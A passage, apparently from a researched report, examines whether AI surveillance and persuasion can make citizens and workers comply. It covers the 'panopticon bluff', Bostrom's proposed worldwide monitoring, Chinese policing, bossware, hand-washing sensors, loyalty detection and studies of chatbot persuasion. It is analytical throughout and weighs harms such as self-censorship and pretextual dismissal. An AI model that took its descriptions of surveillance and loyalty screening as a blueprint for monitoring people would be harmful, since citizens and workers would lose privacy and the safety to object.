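The political scientist James C. Scott described a more general version of the problem in *Seeing Like a State*. Governments find it hard to manage what they can't count, so they reduce local life to simple categories, which Scott called making it legible. A land register might list one owner for a field that several families use in turn. The record helps the tax collector, but an official who treats it as the whole truth will make bad decisions about the field, and the families will learn to give whatever answers the register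 requires. Anastasopoulos and Lian see scores for loyalty and risk as the same kind of simplification. Citizens and officials both learn to produce good scores, so more measurement can leave the state knowing less.

But AI can remove some of the people who distort information. A model in the capital could read every complaint in its original wording, instead of only those that local staff choose to forward. It would also need fewer crude categories, because it can read whole letters. *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, a post on the blog netaskari, says that automated collection has reduced the Chinese system's earlier problem of poor data entry by regional police. Anastasopoulos himself told Gultasli that leaders could in theory choose AI systems that follow their preferences more closely than officials do, although the systems might also serve the vendors' interests.

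This would help with complaints that officials suppress, but not with those that people are too frightened to write. Local officials can also tamper with an automated system, as they reportedly did in Henan when they turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop a protest. Still, governments have long collected taxes using bad records. A ruler might have good enough information to keep order for years, but not to see a crisis coming.

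### The belief that AI sees everything

In the eighteenth century the philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed a circular prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time. The inmates would never know whether the guard was looking, so they would have to behave all the time. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI surveillance has a similar effect, which they call the "panopticon bluff". Governments and vendors boast about what it can do, and people censor themselves even where nobody is watching.

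A bluff can work because deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. In the call-centre example, one reviewer hearing 2% of calls would have been enough if the salespeople had believed the reviewer heard more than 10%.

But people can find out that they have overestimated the chance of being caught. If someone believes that the police catch half of all offenders, they should expect ten neighbours to all break the rule without being caught only about once in a thousand times. Someone who had put the chance at 12% would expect to see this more than a quarter of the time, and would have little reason to change their mind if they did. The more a government exaggerates, the less evidence people need to discover the exaggeration. Preference falsification adds to the danger, because citizens who pretend to be content hide their anger from the ruler.

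Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite experiments on "algorithm aversion", in which people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it. This is weak support, because deciding whether to trust a forecast is very different from deciding whether to risk arrest. Software that gets the wrong people jailed may frighten people more than accurate software does. But people who expect to be punished whatever they do have less reason to obey.

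The bluff could last a long time if people rarely see anyone get away with breaking the rules. Most people who break political rules try to hide it, so their neighbours see only obedience, and the police can publicize a few arrests to keep people afraid. Better AI also makes some of the bluff true. A government that claimed ten years ago that it could unmask any anonymous critic would have been greatly exaggerating. Lermen and colleagues now conclude that writing under a pseudonym gives no meaningful protection.

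Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that recorded protests in China kept rising as digital surveillance spread. They suggest that surveillance may erode the public trust the regime depends on. But they acknowledge that it has made organizing anonymously much harder, and that there might have been far more protests without it. They are more worried about countries that are only now becoming autocratic, whose governments can buy ready-made surveillance systems instead of spending decades building them. Those governments can't so easily acquire an equivalent of China's network of neighbourhood committees, local party officials and police stations.

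## The case for using AI to bring people into line with institutions

Most institutions need people to follow rules for ordinary purposes, such as public safety and tax collection, rather than to suppress a revolt. A nurse who skips hand-washing can carry an infection from one patient to the next, and an inspector who takes a bribe may approve a building that later collapses. Weak compliance also costs governments a lot of money. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people fail to report about 1% of their wages, which employers report to the agency and withhold tax from. The figure is about 55% for income on which the agency gets little or no information from anyone else. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that tax honesty depends heavily on the chance of getting caught.

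### How shared rules let strangers cooperate

In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, Gillian Hadfield (2025) describes human societies as systems for aligning their members. Suppose one forager fetches water and another picks berries. Each can get better at one job only if they're confident of getting a share of what the other brings back. So the group needs rules, such as that everyone helps and everyone eats, and it criticizes or expels people who break them. In this account, societies depend more on people following the rules than on people believing in them. Members don't need the same values, but they do need shared judgments about which conduct is acceptable. They reach these in many ways, from an argument about who left the milk out to a supreme court ruling.

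A group can enforce rules without a state. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, modelled a group whose members do all the punishing themselves, which in practice can mean mocking wrongdoers or refusing to deal with them. The difficulty is getting everyone to punish the same things. In an invented example, a trader gains 10 by cheating and loses 2 for every customer who leaves because of it. Cheating is profitable if four customers leave, but not if six do. If customers disagree about what counts as cheating, too few may leave to make it unprofitable. They need a common source of judgments, such as a council of elders or a court. Hadfield and Weingast find that this source can coordinate the group only if its rulings have certain qualities, including stability, clarity, generality and neutrality.

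*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) shows formally that groups with more "silly rules", such as arbitrary dress codes, do better if the rules are no burden to follow. One reason is that each small breach lets members see whether their neighbours still enforce the group's standards. This benefit would shrink if software enforced the dress code, because members would no longer see whether their neighbours were willing to enforce it.

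Hadfield wants AI systems to learn human norms. This is different from using AI to police people, but it could lead to some policing. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield and co-authors argue that AI agents that run businesses should help punish misconduct, for example by refusing to deal with companies that flout the law. Otherwise, they say, people will have less reason to obey the law as agents replace human customers and partners.

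AI agents may not be ready to bring people into line with institutions. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, put a newcomer agent among others that shared their answers to exam questions only if the newcomer followed an unstated, arbitrary rule. An agent that could only look back at earlier rounds mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it ran on a frontier model. Agents with an added component for working out norms did better, but they also copied the group's meaningless habits, even when the researchers penalized this. In one case the group required a single symbol, and the newcomer concluded that a second symbol and two stray words were compulsory too. An AI supervisor with this weakness could punish staff for breaking rules that don't exist. But the experiment tested only whether agents could follow rules, not enforce them, and an employer can avoid part of the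 problem by writing its rules down.

### The reasons governments and employers give

The official case is mostly about prevention. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, quotes a 2019 report in which the consulting firm Deloitte told governments that "an ounce of prevention really is worth a pound of cure", giving fraud and the opioid epidemic as examples. Deloitte sells advice to governments, so it has an interest in saying this. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made a more careful argument in 1983, ruling that a welfare state needs comprehensive, up-to-date information about society to do its job. The same ruling gave citizens a right to control how others use data about them.

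Employers tend to stress safety. Amazon said in 2021 that accidents had fallen by 48% after it put AI cameras in delivery vans, though its before-and-after figure can't show how much of the fall the cameras caused. Hospitals have tried sensors that record whether staff wash their hands. Enforcing rules with software also leaves less room for bribes and favors to friends. When violations are reliably detected, lighter penalties can be enough to deter them.

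Monitoring can only make people comply with a rule, but AI-led training could also convince them of it by explaining why it exists. An AI tutor could give the explanation in a worker's own language and answer questions about it. Bad interpreting probably cost many of Ford's immigrant workers their profit share. Dialogues with AI have reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which is some evidence that such conversations can change minds.

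Günther criticises perfect compliance but finds some automatic enforcement hard to object to. He asks why a car shouldn't slow itself at a speed limit or refuse to start for a drunk driver. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) would also allow closely regulated uses, such as routine government administration, where they are unlikely to deter people from lawful behaviour.

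### When monitoring might be the price of survival

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much more drastic argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been beneficial and some have been moderately harmful, but one might destroy the civilization that draws it. Building a nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

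Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, or solve problems that require all states to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad.

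Punishment wouldn't deter people who don't care what happens to them, and persuasion wouldn't reach enough of them. Suppose a new weapon might need anywhere from one to a million willing users to ruin civilization, and each factor of ten in that range is equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would then lower the chance of disaster by only about five percentage points, because halving is a change of 0.3 factors of ten and the range spans six. Bostrom's rough figure is a reduction in risk of 5% or 10%.

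So states would have to catch people while they were still preparing. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask the wearer to explain. He estimates that if this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output. False alarms would do less harm here than in a search for future rebels, because the system looks for something a person is already doing and a mistake might lead only to a short conversation. But Bostrom also expects that, after the loss of a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

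The argument depends on several conditions:

- The weapon is easy to make from materials that governments can't take out of circulation.
- No affordable defence against it exists.
- Preparing it takes long enough, and looks unusual enough, for somebody to step in.
- Every country takes part, since a single unwatched workshop could be enough.

Watching individuals also does little to stop a government that is tempted to strike first, and Bostrom thinks it could make wars between states more likely.

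Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not say whether such monitoring would be good overall. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority control every part of life, and make people blandly conventional. His argument supports only the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. As first steps, he suggests background checks in some biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and points to the dangers of relying too much on governance.

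The hardest question is when to build the system, because building it would take years and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building it early and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this would leave a tool for totalitarianism ready for whoever takes power next. Worldwide monitoring under a strong global authority would also remove rebellion and foreign rivals, two of the things that ended past regimes. Anyone who takes both lock-in and Bostrom's argument seriously has to weigh the risk of totalitarian rule against the risk of a catastrophe from a dangerous discovery, when either could be irreversible.

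### What refusers and whistleblowers correct

Institutions are sometimes badly wrong, and it can take disobedience to stop them. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing villagers, and told his crew to shoot at the soldiers if they opened fire. He had the villagers flown to safety and reported the killings, but the army publicly described the day as a victory over enemy fighters. Another soldier, Ron Ridenhour, quietly gathered accounts of the massacre from men who had been there. After leaving the army, he wrote to the Pentagon and members of Congress. His letter led to an investigation, and a court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder.

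The army's rules forbade killing civilians, so Thompson was upholding them against the men in charge on the ground. AI that enforced the written rules might have stopped the massacre, and cameras would have made it harder to hide. But AI that served the commanders could have flagged Ridenhour's conversations long before he had enough evidence to report the massacre. The value of AI enforcement therefore depends on whom the system obeys when an institution's leaders break its rules.

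Hadfield and co-authors make a similar point about whole governments. If officials tell private employers to fire people who oppose an unlawful decree, a lot depends on whether the employers refuse. Early rulers with little power to coerce had to seek consent, because people who disliked their decisions could "refuse to cooperate or leave". At Hadfield's 2025 talk, an audience member worried that AI would free institutions from this dependence on people. Hadfield replied that AI can follow human institutions without voting or sitting as a judge in them, though she agreed that societies have failed to control their most powerful corporations. Her reply doesn't fully answer the worry, since AI that follows orders can still replace the people who would have refused them.

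### Laws that change because people break them

Enforcement can also be so effective that it keeps the law from adapting. In *The right to break the law?*, Custers (2023) compares law to a species that needs mutations in order to adapt. Most mutations and most breaches of the law are harmful, but without any breaches nobody finds out which rules have stopped making sense. Many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and many later repealed them. Under apartheid in South Africa and segregation in the United States, the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules, so it took civil disobedience to get the victims' complaints onto the agenda.

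One good reply is that strict enforcement can get bad laws repealed. Ulysses Grant called it the most effective way to do so in his first inaugural address as US president. Lax enforcement lets lawmakers ignore a bad rule and lets the police use it only against people they dislike. But strict enforcement leads to repeal only if the people who suffer from the rule have some power over it. Motorists annoyed by speed cameras can vote, whereas black South Africans under apartheid could not. The blasphemy laws faded because officials chose not to prosecute, and officials could still make that choice if AI detected every offence. Custers's argument is therefore strongest against technology that makes a breach physically impossible or punishes it without anyone deciding to.

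Günther adds that people who never have to decide whether to follow a rule may lose the ability to judge whether it is a good one. Günther is also concerned that AI could give everyone personal rules, such as a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour for one driver on one rainy afternoon. Nobody would then know what the law required of anyone else, so citizens would find it hard to support each other in resisting it. Personal rules would also undermine the shared judgments that, in Hadfield's account, make cooperation possible.

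### Four tests

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Both press leaders to correct their mistakes, but people can do neither about a system they haven't heard of. This suggests four tests for any use of AI to secure compliance: whether people know about it, can leave, can object safely, and can get the rule changed.

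| Use | Do people know? | Can they leave? | Can they object safely? | Can they change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic speed limits in a democracy | Yes | Only by not driving | Yes | Yes, through elections |
| Ford's home visits | Yes | Yes, by giving up unusually high pay | Doubtful | No |
| Police phone searches in Xinjiang | Not which files count | Hardly | No | No |
| Bostrom's worldwide monitoring | Yes | No | Only if its safeguards hold | Only if its safeguards hold |

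The tests work well in extreme cases but less well in between. If every employer bought the same monitoring software, workers could leave but would gain little by it. Leaving can also weaken the pressure that complaints put on an institution. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because the customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks.

Some people can't be free to leave, including soldiers in battle, prisoners and young children. In other cases, opting out can harm someone else. A surgeon who refuses a hand-washing sensor, for example, may put patients at risk of infection. Bostrom's system has to fail the exit test, because anyone who could leave it could build the weapon. Its legitimacy would depend entirely on people's ability to object and to change the rules, which is also what the system could most easily destroy.

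Persuasion causes a different problem, because people who have spent years with an AI tutor that teaches them to accept a rule may be free to object but never want to. It would help to ask whether they also heard the case against the rule from someone the institution doesn't control.

Silence also does not show that an institution passes, since people may just be hiding what they really think (preference falsification). It is more informative to look for people who did complain and find out whether they kept their jobs and whether anything changed.

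## Does AI monitoring make employees conform?

Researchers have studied electronic monitoring of workers since the 1980s, so workplaces offer unusually good evidence on whether watching people makes them conform. Monitoring can change simple acts that a machine can count, such as washing hands or ringing up a drink. But the effect can fade, and taken together, studies show no gain in overall performance and slightly more rule-breaking among monitored workers than among others. There is no good evidence that AI can tell whether an employee is loyal.

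### What employers record in 2026

In February 2026 Burger King said it was testing Patty, an assistant built on OpenAI's technology, in workers' headsets at 500 US restaurants (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). Patty tells workers recipes, alerts managers when the drinks machine runs low and takes sold-out items off the digital menus. It also tracks how politely workers talk to customers.

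Burger King asked customers and franchisees how to define friendliness, then trained its AI to detect phrases such as "welcome to Burger King", "please" and "thank you", according to HCAMag's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot*. Managers can ask Patty, the AI assistant, how their restaurant is scoring. eWeek's *Burger King's New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness* reports that they get combined figures for the staff and a summary of service. Burger King calls the system a coaching tool and told the Associated Press, "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts."

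A worker can raise this score by saying "thank you" more often without being any friendlier. Burger King's chief digital officer, Thibault Roux, has said the company is working on ways to capture tone as well as words. Some call centres already use AI that tracks the tone, emotion and content of calls and suggests what the worker should say next, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026).

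In October 2026, The People's Technology Coalition, made up of Californian labour groups, described dozens of more intrusive products in *Bossware Comes to California*. Some record workers' faces, eye movements, gait or voices, and some keep collecting data after working hours, according to *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026). The coalition found that some employers secretly track workers' emotional states, which California has since banned. The coalition wants stricter laws, and it relied on accounts from 25 workers, which can show that a practice exists but not how common it is.

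Tung, Sonn and colleagues (2025) point out in *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* that monitoring software can also flag infractions a manager would have missed and add up minor ones into a case for discipline. Suppose a worker breaks a petty rule on one shift in ten, or about 25 times a year. A supervisor who notices a tenth of these breaches records two or three. Software that detects nearly all of them records about 25, enough to justify dismissing almost anyone.

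No employer can dismiss everyone, so managers then have to choose whom to excuse. Automatic enforcement, which is supposed to reduce favouritism, here gives managers more room for it, because they can dismiss a union organizer for something that everybody does. Union organizers reported electronic surveillance of workers in 14% of US union elections in 1999–2003 and 32% in 2016–2021 (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024, *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*).

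### How common is it?

Estimates of how common workplace monitoring is range from 14.5% to 90%, mostly because the surveys covered different people and different things. Hertel-Fernandez asked US workers about any electronic monitoring, including cameras and the tracking of work computers. The American Job Quality Survey, which Gallup helped run, covered only technology that monitors work performance. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, asked managers whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) compared several European surveys.

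| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hertel-Fernandez, 2024 | 1,273 US workers | Any electronic monitoring | 69% of workers |
| American Job Quality Survey, 2025 | 18,429 working US adults | Technology that monitors performance | 42% of employees |
| OECD | Over 6,000 managers in six countries | At least one of 15 kinds of tool | 90% in the US, 79% in four European countries, 40% in Japan |
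| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | EU workers | Algorithmic management that affects them | 42% of workers |
| European Survey of Enterprises, 2024 | EU firms | Use of algorithmic management | 14.5% of firms |

None of these figures measures AI use. The OECD notes that the tools in its survey don't necessarily use AI, and its definition covers software that collects data about workers without analysing it, so a firm would count if it used only a scheduling program. The figure closest to Patty comes from TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. Its *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* cites the same survey as finding that 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations.

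In the American Job Quality Survey, 17% of employees weren't sure whether their employer monitored them. Hertel-Fernandez warns that workers can overlook real monitoring or imagine monitoring that doesn't exist, so the answers measure what workers believe.

Most monitored workers don't seem outraged. In a US survey described in Workplace Insight's *Workplace monitoring is a fact of working life in the US*, 69% said their employer monitored them an appropriate amount. They may mean it, since one of the most common kinds of monitoring is recording hours worked, which helps people get paid correctly.

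### What happens on average

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many studies into one estimate. It covers 70 samples of workers and experimental participants and reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
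|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful conduct | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. But even the top of the range for performance would be too small to matter much, which is a problem for employers. A 2022 meta-analysis of more than 23,000 people by Daniel Ravid, a management researcher, also found no link between monitoring and performance, and every type of monitoring tended to increase stress, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*.

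The result for rule-breaking is the weakest of the four, although it seems to directly answer whether monitoring makes employees conform. It comes from 11 samples with 2,815 people and relies on what workers admitted or their colleagues reported. Most of the studies compared people who already had more or less monitoring, so rule-breaking could have led to the monitoring, as when a shop installs cameras because it has a lot of theft.

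The effect also seems to vary a lot across settings. If it follows a bell curve with the spread that Siegel and colleagues estimate, monitoring is associated with less rule-breaking in nearly three out of ten settings. An employer therefore can't assume that monitoring will either work or backfire.

The effects of monitoring depend partly on how employers use it. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between monitoring and stress when the system gave workers feedback, and about zero when it didn't. AI makes constant feedback easy to give, so call-centre software that comments on every call may add to workers' stress. Ravid's meta-analysis found that workers thought monitoring fairer when they understood how it worked and what the data was for.

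Hertel-Fernandez found that monitoring meant to protect workers or improve their work was not linked to poor well-being, whereas monitoring used to discipline workers or discourage them from speaking up was strongly linked to it. But his survey recorded only workers' own impressions at one point in time. Someone who already hates the job may see a camera as a threat, while a happier colleague thinks it is there for safety.

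Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, long before software could assess a conversation. The researchers also left out studies of hand-washing in hospitals, because hand-washing is a single, well-defined act and most jobs involve many kinds of behaviour. That was reasonable for a study of performance, but it excluded evidence about the kind of rule that monitoring should be best at enforcing.

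### Rules that a machine can check

Staats, Dai and colleagues studied a hand-cleaning rule for healthcare workers in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*. Healthcare workers on average clean their hands less than half of the times they should. The researchers followed more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Sensors recorded whether each caregiver used a soap or sanitizer dispenser when the rules required it.

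Hand-washing compliance rose sharply at first and then slowly declined. After three years it had returned to its level in the first month of monitoring, according to KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand washing puzzle* (2018). The researchers calculated that ten years of such decline would erase the whole improvement. The monitoring was still working, but they concluded that managers have to keep acting on the data.

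Some units then stopped monitoring individuals, but their dispensers still counted total uses. Compliance fell below its level before monitoring, which surprised Staats and colleagues. The deterrence condition predicts only a return to that level. Caregivers may have begun to wash their hands because of the sensors, and lost some of the concern for patients that used to motivate them. They may also have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that the hospital no longer cared. If the managers of those units had already lost interest in hand-washing, that could also explain some of the drop.

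*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied theft at 392 restaurants owned by five US companies. The companies installed software that searched till records for signs that waiters were stealing, such as suspicious changes to a bill after the customer had paid. Restaurants got the software at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet have it. Identifiable theft fell by 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%.

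Revenue rose by far more than the value of the theft that the software stopped. Pierce and colleagues argue that waiters who could no longer steal put more effort into selling food and drink, which also earned them tips. Some of the gain could instead come from a drop in theft that the software couldn't detect. Most of the change came from the same waiters behaving differently, rather than from restaurants replacing dishonest waiters with honest ones. This is strong evidence that monitoring can improve both compliance and performance when it removes an option that competes with the work.

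Monitoring can improve work that it doesn't measure or reward. In *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020) ran a field experiment with remote workers in Kenya, making the monitors' activity more visible without changing pay or the monitoring technology. The workers then did better on parts of the task that didn't affect their pay. Reminding people that someone is checking may therefore produce some of the improvement that employers expect from better software.

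### What workers hide or sacrifice

Monitoring can make employees follow a rule without achieving the rule's purpose. The daily limit on truck drivers' hours is meant to prevent crashes. According to a 2020 study described in Scientific American, drivers with electronic monitoring became less likely to exceed the limit but more likely to crash. A driver who can no longer work an extra half hour has a reason to drive faster.

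Comparing workers with each other can add to this pressure. In *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of how workers discuss surveillance on Reddit, one post describes warehouses, delivery companies and call centres that discipline people for being slower than average. Workers cut corners on quality and safety to improve their times, which raises the average they all have to beat. Some will be below it however hard everyone works. Hertel-Fernandez found that workers who reported more intensive productivity monitoring also reported more anxiety and injuries, even after he adjusted for differences between workers and workplaces.

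Workers may also hide improvements. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), the management researcher Ethan Bernstein placed students as ordinary workers in a mobile-phone factory in southern China, where managers could see the whole floor. Experienced workers taught the students faster ways to assemble phones but told them to use the official method whenever a manager came near, because hiding a good idea was easier than explaining it. When Bernstein had curtains put up around some production lines, their output rose by 10–15%.

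The factory managers saw almost perfect compliance, but it reduced output and deprived them of information about how to improve the work. The case for permanent conformity depends on an institution being able to monitor people closely without losing honest information, which this factory couldn't do. AI cameras could make the problem worse by reporting each unofficial shortcut as an error. They could also reveal that a shortcut was faster, but only if the company had set them up to look for improvements and workers still dared to try any.

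### Do people resist AI more than human supervisors?

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments with a total of about 1,200 people. In one, participants thought up ideas for a theme park while either a person or an AI system supposedly monitored them. Both groups received a message telling them to come up with more ideas. More than 30% of those who thought AI was monitoring them criticized the surveillance, compared with about 7% of those who thought a person was. The AI group also produced fewer ideas.

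In another experiment, people imagined working in a call centre. Those who imagined AI monitoring felt they had less freedom and were more likely to say they would resist. This difference shrank when the researchers said the AI was meant to help workers improve, which is also how Burger King describes Patty. But participants in a short experiment can criticize the system without risking their jobs. Siegel and colleagues found no link between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies but a correlation of 0.16 in real workplaces, so experiments may also miss some of the harm.

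Employees may resent AI monitoring partly because it can be hard to know whom to argue with. Lansing reports cases from California in which employers dismissed workers who then couldn't find out whom to appeal to. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers using such tools said it was unclear who was responsible for a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's reasoning.

AI that helps employees do their jobs can have a lasting effect on their work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced software that read their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could ignore. With the software, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners improved the most, and came to write more like the best agents. When the software broke down, agents who had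 used it still did better than they had before it was introduced.

AI made these workers more alike, and part of the change lasted when they worked without it, unlike the improvement in hand-washing. But the software taught them skills that made their own work easier, and the study doesn't show that they cared more about the company. It also didn't test AI used for discipline. None of the field studies described here tested a system in which a language model listens to workers and reports their lapses to a manager, so the evidence about such systems is still mostly indirect.

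### Can monitoring detect disloyalty?

An employer may want to know what workers think as well as what they do. In April 2025 Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that political appointees had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency about plans to monitor staff with AI. The system would look for language hostile to President Donald Trump or to Elon Musk, who then led the administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE. The agency said it was looking at AI to make its work more efficient, but denied using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE.

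The story doesn't establish that such a system ever operated. But one manager reportedly warned staff to be careful about what they said and typed, and a warning like that can silence people even if no software is running. If the system existed, it would have searched office computers for hostile statements, which language models can do reasonably well. But it couldn't have shown that employees who wrote nothing hostile were loyal, because critics who had heard about the search could have kept their messages bland.

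In July 2022 an AI institute in Hefei, China, claimed to measure belief more directly. It announced that it had developed software to judge how well Communist Party members had absorbed their political education. The software was said to analyse their facial expressions and brain waves as they studied. The announcement drew criticism and soon disappeared from the internet. It is evidence that somebody wanted such a tool and perhaps built a prototype, but not that the tool worked.

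Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed more than a thousand studies in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and concluded that facial movements alone are not a reliable guide even to emotions. On average, adults in the studies scowled less than 30% of the time when they were angry. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration or a headache.

Suppose a worker is angry in 50 out of 1,000 moments, and scowls in 30% of the angry moments and 5% of the others. That makes 15 angry scowls and about 48 scowls without anger. A camera that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would be wrong about three quarters of the time, and it would miss 35 of the 50 angry moments. Better cameras can't fix this, because scowls are only weakly linked to anger. Adding voice and context might help, as it does when people judge each other.

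AI has done better at guessing stable political views. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used photographs of more than a million people from Facebook and a dating site. Given one liberal and one conservative, an algorithm told them apart 72% of the time, compared with 55% for human judges and 50% for guessing. But these people had no reason to disguise themselves. A general political leaning is also different from loyalty to an employer or a party, and guessing it from an old photograph doesn't show whether a lecture last week had any effect on the person.

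Loyalty is also hard to learn from data. To train a system to recognize tired drivers, engineers can check its output against reaction times or how long someone has been awake. Scientific American reports that an Australian mining company reduced fatigue-related accidents to almost zero with headbands that track brain waves. The miners had reason to want the system to work, since those accidents could have killed them. Nobody has a comparable independent measure of loyalty. If developers rely on people's own declarations, they will label successful pretenders as loyal, and the system will learn to classify convincing pretence as loyalty.

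Governments have long used the polygraph, or lie detector, to screen employees. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees that included ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. The council concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough to rely on for screening, though it accepted that fear of the test might deter some spies. AI sold as a test of loyalty could likewise be too inaccurate to rely on but still deter some people through fear.

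### Compliance without conviction

A field experiment at a large US gas company comes closest to showing what monitored workers think and feel. Sensors in trucks, computers and handheld devices already recorded how the mechanics spent their time, but only supervisors could see the results. In *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data*, Bernstein and Li (2026) had the company show mechanics at four work centres their own and their teammates' daily figures. Mechanics at seven other centres still could not see the data.

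Time that the company classed as nonproductive fell by 11% relative to the other centres. But productive time, meaning work that brought in revenue, did not clearly increase. The mechanics talked much more about not wanting to stand out for wasting time than about doing more productive work. One said that the figures led people to "conform, not excel". The improvement was larger among people who took little interest in the work for its own sake, and among those who thought their supervisors gave them little support.

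This suggests that monitoring can partly replace conviction in people who lack it, but does less for people who already have it. The company had been collecting the same data all along. The mechanics changed their behaviour because they could now see it and knew their teammates could too.

A 2024 study of freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, suggests that managers can also keep their best workers productive by recognizing good work instead of monitoring it. Scientific American reports that the best performers' productivity fell by nearly 20% when they were allowed to turn off the monitoring software but weren't told why. It didn't fall when they were told that they had earned this by doing excellent work.

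An employer that needs only compliance may not care about this, because it can keep the software running for as long as the rule matters. But if it wants employees to believe in the rule, it has to persuade them, and the hospitals' experience suggests that monitoring them first could make that harder.

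## Can an institution change minds with AI persuasion?

An AI system that openly argues with someone for about ten minutes can move that person's opinion by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale, though most of the change fades within months. A chatbot that quietly adds its arguments while people use it for everyday tasks hardly changes their opinions. Companies that sell chatbots can't make their customers sit through an open argument, but employers, schools, armies and prisons can require people to. No one seems to have tested whether AI persuasion works on people who are required to take part.

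### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. In them, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models that argued for it, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved about nine points towards the model's side. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

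The researchers varied several features of the models to see which mattered most.

| Change to the AI | Effect without the change (points) | Gain from the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used to train it | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A reward model to choose its replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| A reward model to choose its replies (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
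| Information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

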